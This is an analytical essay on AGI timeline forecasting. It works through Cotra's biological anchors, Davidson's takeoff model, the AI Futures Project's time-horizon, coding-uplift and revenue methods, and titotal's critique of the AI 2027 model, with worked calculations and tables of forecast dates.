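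| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry, about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime figure is a simple multiplication. A brain does perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, and thirty years contain about 10^9 seconds. The neural-network anchors have one more factor:

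training FLOP = FLOP per second of running × seconds per example × number of examples

"Horizon" here means how long the system has to act before it can learn whether it did well, which is different from METR's time horizon. A network that uses 10^16 FLOP per second and needs 10^14 examples would take 10^30 FLOP to train if each example lasted one second, and 10^36 FLOP if each lasted a million seconds (about twelve days). Much of the disagreement about the training compute requirement is therefore about whether an AI can learn long jobs by practising short ones.

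To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra looked for the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP required with 2020 algorithms

She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about a billion dollars in 2025, and that this would double every two years until it reached 1% of America's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

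This example uses rounded values close to Cotra's and a requirement of 10^36 FLOP. If a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Algorithms would by then be four times as efficient as in 2020, so the run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Growth in spending and improvements in hardware and algorithms together multiply this figure by about 2.5 a year until spending reaches its limit in 2042, and by about 1.8 a year afterwards. The total passes 10^36 in 2050. Cotra did this for a distribution of requirements and also capped improvements in hardware and algorithms. Her median was about 2050.

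In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, because she had lowered the bar to an AI that could take over AI research and thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. She now works at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

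### Why 2050 was probably too late

Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that forecasters had no models, but in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) he rejected a very detailed one. His main objection was that brains and AIs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a smooth trend. People had measured how much less computation it took to repeat an old result, which misses new methods that do things the old ones couldn't do with any amount of computation. He added that the report's estimate of 2050 was thirty years after its publication, and that people have long joked that AI is always thirty years away.

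Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that he used the anchors to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If AI companies could one day afford to train a brain-sized network on very long tasks, or even to repeat something like evolution's search, then AGI this century looked likely even without a great new idea. A new idea would only make it come sooner. This seems a reasonable use of the model, though it sets aside the 2050 median that most readers took from the report. It also assumes that a large enough training run would be sufficient, which Benson-Tilsen doubts.

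In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked what had gone wrong with the forecast. He thought that most of the report's contested assumptions had turned out well and blamed the late date mainly on its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimate works out to efficiency gains of about 30% a year, but the real figure was nearer 200%, which means algorithms tripled in efficiency each year.

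With that correction, tripling from 2020 and everything else unchanged, the rounded calculation passes 10^36 FLOP in 2034 instead of 2050. Yudkowsky was therefore right to distrust the algorithmic trend, and probably right that 2050 was too late. But the mistake could be corrected by measuring one number, while still using the brain to estimate how much compute AGI requires. Nobody yet knows whether the brain is a good guide to that requirement, because no training run has produced AGI.

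### Adding automated research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not AI helps to improve them. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) changed this. It keeps a requirement based on the brain and runs in a loop:

1. Spending, hardware and algorithms determine this year's effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines what share of research tasks AI can do.
3. That share, together with the computation available for running AI workers and for experiments, determines how much research gets done.
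4. The research improves chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute for the next step.

Davidson's central estimate was that AI would need 10^36 FLOP to do every cognitive task, and he thought it could do 20% of the tasks with a ten-thousandth of that compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would cross that gap in four years. If automation doubled the pace from the halfway point, it would take three.

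The third and fourth steps need a rule for how much progress a given amount of research buys. The AI Futures Project describes the rule in both models as semi-endogenous growth, which is the economists' model that Davidson had already used for his priors. Applied to software, with S for its efficiency and R for the amount of research, it makes the growth rate of S

δ × R × S^(φ−1)

where φ again describes how earlier progress affects later work. When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves unless research increases. With φ at 0, for example, each doubling of efficiency means that the next one needs twice as much research per month to arrive as quickly.

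Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more research, because the same chips can run more AI workers. If R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate of software becomes proportional to S^φ. That rate increases over time if φ is above 0, stays constant if φ is 0, and decreases if φ is below 0, so a small error in φ can change the forecast from accelerating growth to slowing growth. The assumption that R rises in proportion to S is generous, because research also needs experiments, and running more AI workers on the same chips leaves less computation for experiments.

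Epoch AI's GATE puts a similar loop inside a model of the whole economy. Automation raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to spend on more chips. A forecaster who uses GATE has to assume how investors behave instead of assuming a path for spending.

The AI Futures Project reports that the Full Takeoff Model gave a date of 2040 with Davidson's settings, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when corrected for the faster growth in computing power and algorithms since then. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. Neither model's developers claim that it is good at describing what happens after AI has automated all AI research.

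### The AI Futures Model, first stage

The AI Futures Project thought METR's time horizons were better evidence of the requirement than the brain was, so its December 2025 model takes the requirement from them. The model divides the future into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, at which point a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. More precisely, an AI counts as an automated coder if, in a present-day company, it would get as much coding done with no humans as the human coders would with no AI.

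To estimate when an automated coder will arrive, the model first fits a relation between effective compute and the 80% time horizon. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder needs, and the relation gives the effective compute required. The model then uses separate projections of chips, staff and software progress to estimate when a company will have that much effective compute. Projected software progress speeds up as AI contributes more to coding. The model repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the forecaster's ranges, which produces a distribution of dates.

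Kokotajlo's changes in April 2026 illustrate how much the inputs matter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. METR's best 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours. On a plain exponential, reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings, which at 5.5 months each leads to October 2031. Reaching one working year takes 10.4 doublings, which at 4 months each leads to October 2029. Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both medians are more than a year earlier than the exponential's dates, so the rest of his model brings the date forward, even though it includes a slowdown in the growth of chips and staff.

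Much of that difference comes from the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. If every doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time of the last, and the first takes D months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

D + Dq + Dq² + … = D / (1 − q)

With the last section's values, 4 months for D and 0.9 for q, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

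In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that replacing the curve in his model with a plain exponential, and changing nothing else, delayed his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of recent years, he got 2030. Forecasters disagree on theoretical grounds about which curve to use, and the measurements so far are too noisy to show which is right.

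### Research taste and the limits on experiments

An automated coder can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on the company's chips. If those chips are already busy, coding ten times faster won't produce ten times as many results. In the model's second stage, progress therefore depends increasingly on research taste, the skill of choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better taste raises the value of each experiment, so it helps even when the company can't run more of them.

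The forecasters estimate how much more value the best human researcher gets from each experiment than the median researcher does. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported estimates of 4 times from Kokotajlo, 4 times from Lifland (up from 3.7) and 4.35 times from their colleague Brendan Halstead. By these estimates, a company that replaced median research taste with the best human taste would gain about as much as if it had four times the chips for experiments. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete.

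The length of this stage depends partly on how good AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, is when coding becomes automatic. Years of work would remain if the AI coded superbly but chose experiments like a beginner, and much less if it already chose about as well as the median researcher.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The milestones include top-expert-dominating AI, which matches the best human experts and so meets most definitions of AGI. Superintelligence comes later and must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

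Whether progress explodes at this point depends on a ratio that the AI Futures Project calls b. This is the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took, if only research taste improves. Taste improves as AI does, which lowers b, but good ideas also get harder to find, which raises it. Ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first one if b is 0.7, and 26 times as long if b is 1.2.

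With Lifland's settings, the median b was about 1.2, so the typical simulation had no explosion from taste alone. But b was below 1, low enough for such an explosion, in 38% of the simulations, including 17% where it was below 0.7. More chips and better coding also drive progress, so AI can still reach superintelligence when b is 1 or higher, but more slowly. The simulated takeoffs ranged from one lasting a few months to one that stalled until the company had built more data centres.

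A better training algorithm has no effect until a company trains a new model with it, which takes time. The AI Futures Project later noticed that it had left out this delay, and in August 2026 it began to simulate the training run. This change made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

It also corrected a version of the double counting described in the last section. The model had assumed that progress today was as fast as it would be if only humans did the research. If AI is already helping, effective compute has been growing faster than the model assumed, and each past doubling of the time horizon took more effective compute than the model had estimated. The model combined this underestimate with a projection that did include AI's help, so its dates were too early.

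### Coding uplift as a requirement

The August version also added two ways to set the requirement. The forecasters found it hard to say what time horizon an automated coder needs, so they now prefer coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a version simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and D the time in which uplift minus one doubles, then the wait is

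D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the required uplift and 5 months for the doubling time. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that leads to May 2028. The table changes one of his values at a time:

| Change | Doublings | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
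| Today's uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Uplift has an advantage over time horizons because the forecast date depends less on the required value. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. Forecasters have considered required time horizons that differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and even if time horizons double every four months, a factor of a thousand shifts the date by more than three years.

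The weakness is that nobody knows today's uplift. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Employees in an April 2026 Anthropic survey gave an average estimate of 4. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which presumably implies a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between these figures.

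There is even less evidence for the doubling time. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling about every two months. The second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's usual trend, and correcting for that gives 3.5 months. But the AI Futures Project notes that the 1.25 is the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. Someone who believes METR's 1.2 has little reason to accept any of these doubling times, since they come from the surveys that produced the 4. If she rejects them, the 33 months in the table could be much too short.

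A later survey at OpenAI gives another way to estimate uplift. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply its output by about 1/0.6, or 1.7. That agrees with Greenblatt's estimate, though the answers are still people's opinions of their tools. The question is also useful because it closely resembles the definition of an automated coder, which a company has when it would give up all of its engineers to keep its agents.

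One of the project's readers doubted that uplift could measure this at all, because a speed-up of human coders, however large, isn't evidence that AI can work without them. His objection holds even at an uplift of 20, exactly Kokotajlo's requirement. A programmer would reach that uplift if AI did 95% of her work instantly and none of the other 5%, but a company that dismissed its engineers would still get no finished software.

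The full model deals with this by describing how the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with its capability. The forecaster sets today's uplift, how far the hardest tasks lag behind the rest, and the capability at which AI can do every task. If she anchors the model on uplift, she replaces that capability with how fast uplift is growing now, and the model calculates when AI will be able to do every task. The share follows an S-shaped curve that is certain to pass 100% eventually, because its ceiling is set above 100% to reflect the forecasters' belief that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

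The guess about how far AI lags on the hardest tasks is therefore important. In OpenAI's data from 2026, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. If AI improves slowly at the hardest tasks, uplift could keep growing substantially for years while companies kept their engineers.

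### Revenue as a requirement

The other new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company, on the theory that customers pay for what AI can do. The AI Futures Project had tried a cruder version in December 2025, when AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. To reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world, revenue had to grow 5,000-fold. At that rate, this would take log(5,000)/log(4.1), or six years, which gave a date of the end of 2031.

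The August version relates revenue to capability instead of to time. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. A forecaster then guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when it first has an automated coder. If she guesses thirty times today's revenue, the index has to rise by about 22 points, which takes 18 months at the current rate. An advantage is that a shortage of data centres would slow the index and so delay the forecast date.

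Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on much more than capability. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, or by charging more for the same model. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their central estimate instead of tenfold. At sixfold a year, the same thirtyfold increase takes 23 months.

Each forecaster combined the three methods, with the most weight on uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that they gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since he chose the values before calculating the dates. But the methods are not independent, because each one estimates only how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and all three use the same projection of when a company will have that much. If that projection is wrong, all three dates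 will be wrong in the same direction.

### The dates in August and November 2026

These were the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published on 16 August 2026 for an automated coder, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
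| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date the simple uplift calculation gives with his parameter values. In the full model, uplift minus one doubles faster as coding approaches full automation, and AI's help with research speeds up the growth of effective compute. The three men use the same equations, but their medians are more than two years apart and their 90% dates are forty years apart. Because the model is written down, readers can trace such differences to particular values.

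*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replaced the August forecasts after less than three months. It came out on 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. All its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for the superhuman researcher, with a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. An AI that replaces human researchers has to be able to write their code, so the August medians that put an automated coder after 2027 are also out of date.

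METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Under the most aggressive version of the August model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

They responded partly with simple extrapolations, which gave these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

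| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

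The last method uses the old model and changes only which simulations count. Fewer than 400 of Kokotajlo's 10,000 simulated futures had AI multiplying progress by 1.7 or more in November. In those futures, AI's taste is already good and automation feeds back strongly, so nearly all of them continue very fast. When the forecasters also required a multiplier of only 1.2 in May, the date became later.

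This is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise, but any error in METR's estimate carries over to the date. A true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would not have surprised METR. If the overall speed-up is 1.3 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's multiplier is only about 1.24. The estimate also depends on which AI models it includes. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it was about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's newest internal models, and that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. A result with less than a 4% probability under a forecasting model may also mean that the model is wrong, in which case its few matching simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for such faults and reached no firm conclusion.

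In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought that people who changed their forecasts so much in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already reporting fast progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were reading too much into them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but not whether an AI that is superb at AI research would soon be superb at everything else. People who expect AGI to be distant usually deny that it would, arguing for example that AI will still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Here he has found a weakness in the model. The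 AI Futures Project itself called its translation from AI research skills to general abilities very rough. The November forecast of top-expert-dominating AI depends on that translation, while the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher does not.

Tadepalli's other objection affects both. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but he thinks Anthropic's experiment compute is a likely one. The AI Futures Model treats experiment compute as a separate input, and more of it speeds up progress whether or not AI does any of the research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and half of the increase comes from extra experiments, AI's own multiplier would be about 1.45. That is much closer to the August model's prediction, and it would weaken the case for 2027.

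Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said the redacted material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

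## Judgement inside the models, and the record of both kinds of forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecasters put different numbers, most of them judgements, into the same equations, so their dates differ by years. The project's first timelines model, released with *AI 2027* in April 2025, shows how much such judgements can matter. An outsider published a detailed critique of the model, and the forecasters later calculated which of their own changes to it had shifted its forecast date.

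### The guesses in the AI 2027 model

The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, which is a higher bar than an automated coder. A superhuman coder had to do as much coding as a company's human coders would if the company had thirty copies of each of them, all working thirty times as fast.

The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

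They also had to choose a growth curve. Lifland gave 45% to a plain exponential, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, he said he had expected growth to be faster than exponential, but gave the first two curves equal weight because he knew of little supporting data and many people disagreed. He chose the 10% reduction in doubling time even more roughly, recalling the reasoning as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable".

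This table follows both curves from the same starting values, leaving out the extra speed that the model added for AI's help with research:

| Time since the start | 80% horizon, plain exponential | 80% horizon, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 months | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 months | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about five working years) |
| 45 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

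METR's best 80% horizon in April 2026, a year after the model came out, was 1.5 hours. That is close to both curves, so a year of data provided almost no evidence about which was right. Two years later, the curves differ by a factor of about 150.

The choice of curve also determines how much the other guesses matter. On the exponential curve, raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to ten years delays the superhuman coder by 28 months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the delay is only 8 months, so Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree by a factor of 80 about the required horizon and still forecast similar dates.

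### What titotal found

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. In the formula with shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, whatever its starting value. If AI had begun with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the exponential formula would take 13 years longer to reach ten working years, while the formula with shrinking doubling times would take only 8 months longer.

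A Reddit user tried this in the project's own simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many of the simulated futures used other curves. The date when the curve reaches infinity depends mainly on the 10%, which the original model treated as certain. At 5% the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and at 15% after 30.

titotal granted that a formula can break down eventually and still be a good approximation for a few years. But there should then be a reason to choose it, and the forecasters' reasons were weak:

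- AI companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. This would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against the curve, and Lifland agreed to drop it.
- Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.
- METR's trend had sped up. But it could have moved to a faster exponential, or the faster growth could have been temporary.
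- An AI that beats people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon. The forecasters themselves were unsure how much this said about the next few years.

The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's help with research. Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3–30%. METR's data at the time consisted of 11 points, too few to choose between models with many adjustable numbers. To demonstrate this, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the data, if the forecaster may give a plausible reason for ignoring some of it:

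| Assumption about the 80% horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast exponential of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually and never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
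| Growth levels off at about ten hours | Never | Never |

The first two curves have since missed their mid-2026 dates. The best systems in autumn 2026 reportedly had a 50% horizon of about a working week, and their 80% horizons must be shorter. The other four curves are still possible.

The forecasters preferred their second method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. In their write-up they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but their simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. The curve also relied on judgement, because someone had to decide where scores would level off. When titotal let a program choose the ceiling, the resulting curve implied that progress was nearly over. Lifland answered that a ceiling of 0.5 made no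 sense when known solutions already scored 1.0. He seems right, and he was relying on knowledge that wasn't in the data points.

Lifland replied to the critique for himself and Kokotajlo. They acknowledged several errors and paid titotal $500 for finding them, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland at first wrote that the critique would not move their median much, and later added that it might. An updated version of the model, already online by then, had medians of 2029 and 2030 and gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed titotal's work but argued that in several places it demanded too close a match to past data. That complaint is fair for a feature like AI's help with research, which forecasters expect to be much larger in the future than in the past, but it is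 a weaker defence of the 10%, which had no data and little argument behind it.

### Five years from corrections

The December 2025 model gave much later dates. With Lifland's median values, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with shrinking doublings and in September 2028 with a plain exponential. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger difference, of about five years:

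| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI with research before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as a limit on research | About 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The project concluded that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

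Part of the two-year item came from a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that help continued. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so the same help produces smaller gains later. Lifland gave the extreme case of an AI that would speed up today's research a million times. Even that AI would make very little progress if software were already almost as efficient as it could be. A programming error in how the model filled in the years before the superhuman coder added to the overestimate. Lifland credits another outside reader, Peter Johnson, with pointing out problems before titotal did.

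A model's published range can't reflect mistakes that its makers haven't noticed. The forecasters ran the April 2025 model thousands of times with different values, but every run contained the same error about diminishing returns. Anyone who wanted to allow for such errors would have had to widen the range by judgement.

Correcting the errors didn't settle the date either. By November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, close to what the faulty model had implied. The old reasoning about diminishing returns was still wrong. A model can contain a mistake and still give an accurate date, because other mistakes cancel it out or the forecaster was lucky.

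### The last step from model to forecast

Forecasters add more judgement after the model has run. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, but he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

His earlier experience had encouraged him to do this. The April 2025 model had forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, while he had said 2030, and by December he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But no superhuman coder had arrived yet, so he was comparing his old judgement with a newer model, not with the actual outcome. The forecasts of November 2026 then made the earlier date look better again.

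Undiscovered mistakes are also not an obvious reason to make a date later. They could be in either direction, so the natural response is to widen the range at both ends. Lifland had some grounds for moving the date later, because most of the errors that he and others had found so far had made it too early. But METR's assessment suggested that the model underestimated AI's effect on research, which would have made the date too late.

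Kokotajlo's intuition conflicted more sharply with the model. In December 2025, his intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* but take a year or two longer, and he found it hard to believe that an automated coder was more than five years away. The model gave later dates. He wrote that his intuitions were probably wrong and that he was mostly going with the model, though he had learned over a decade to trust them somewhat. He kept the model's median but widened the distribution, giving a 9% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

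He also weighed a general wish to be cautious, which favoured a later date, against private information that favoured an earlier one. He expected that information to shorten his forecast within a few months. Rerunning the model with his settings doesn't show a reader how he weighed the two. Over the next eight months, his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to November 2027, back towards the intuition he had overruled. The milestone hasn't arrived, so this shift doesn't show that the intuition was right.

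Brendan Halstead made a different kind of adjustment in August 2026. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He also set limits on the simulated time from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. In a quarter of the simulations he made it last at least six months, because real research has steps the model leaves out. In most simulations he capped it at two, five or ten years, because the model ignores AI's help in designing and making chips. These rules are explicit enough for someone else to apply, though he had to guess the numbers.

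### When three methods agree

In August 2026, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that date to the extent that the methods share errors.

Suppose each of the three methods has a typical error of 24 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three forecasts has a typical error of 24/√3, or about 14 months, because errors in different directions partly cancel out.

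But the three methods use the same projection of chips, staff and software. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is

24 × √((1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3) ≈ 22 months

which is barely better than using one method.

The same person also chose the inputs. Someone who already expects an automated coder around the end of 2027 may find an uplift requirement of 20 plausible and one of 200 absurd partly because of that expectation. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased in this way. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. A better test would be for three people who don't know each other's dates to each estimate the inputs for one method.

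Kokotajlo compared the result with a fourth estimate, from the project's grading of *AI 2027*. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This estimate depended less on the new model's equations, but he had also helped to write the scenario.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR then estimated that AI's effect on research was much larger than the August model had predicted. All three methods had used the same rules for that effect, so they may share an error that their agreement couldn't have revealed. If METR's estimate is too high, the August dates may turn out to be more accurate than the November ones.

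### Whether guesses are better written down

Lifland argued that people need to forecast AGI, that any forecast covering all the important factors has to include some guesses, and that forecasters should publish those guesses so others can correct them. He thought the *AI 2027* model was the least bad one available. titotal wanted even the least bad model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a demonstrated fit to data before anyone bases decisions on it. On this view, people who can't predict AI's progress should choose plans that would work under very different outcomes.

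The critique is good evidence for Lifland's argument. titotal could find the infinite date, run the model backwards and replace the curve because the project had published its code, whereas nobody could test Chloe's feeling that AGI will arrive in 2032 in this way. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who admired titotal's critique said they set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying the simulation. Someone who rejects one assumption can keep the rest of the model and see how the forecast changes. By Lifland's account, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was still above 10% without faster-than-exponential growth.

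On the other side, one commenter thought that when a result is very sensitive to a few values and the forecaster picks values that feel right, she might as well draw the graph by hand. That seems too strong, because a hand-drawn line wouldn't show that making each doubling 5% easier instead of 10% moves the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to 90. But the criticism holds for readers who see only the line. The model didn't produce the graph that the project had used to present its forecast. The graph's caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%, and the graph left out the two earliest AI systems. Members of the project had shared versions of it with new results added and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model's typical output.

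Publishing the code also doesn't ensure that corrections reach the people who saw the forecast. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and titotal saw some of them base life decisions on it. Probably few of them read a long article about the simulation. Another critic wanted readers to be told at the start of the write-up that two assumptions, about shrinking doublings and about AI's help with research, almost entirely determined the early date. Lifland conceded that the write-up didn't prominently explain how much depended on judgement. He had thought this was obvious for any AGI forecast, and hesitated to add a warning because readers might then dismiss the work as useless.

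A third commenter proposed that a forecaster who can't say why her central estimate should be 40 rather than 50 should use both and report the range of results. For the shrinking doublings, that might mean using every value from 5% to 15%, so the curve would reach infinity after anywhere from 30 to 90 months. Drawing a random value for each simulation and reporting only the median instead gives readers a single year and hides that the forecaster had no reason to prefer it. Lifland agreed that nobody could estimate such values precisely, but thought the work was valuable because it offered new frameworks for thinking about timelines and made the forecasters' reasoning easier to see.

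He has since tried to make the guess more systematic. For the newer model, he first wrote down how much harder he thought AI would find various jumps in task length, without calculating what this implied for the curve. He then chose the shrinkage that best matched his answers, giving some weight to past data. The result still relies on intuition, but he can state the steps, and someone with different views about the jumps can repeat them. He called this reliance unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extrapolate and what each level of it means.

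### The record of intuition

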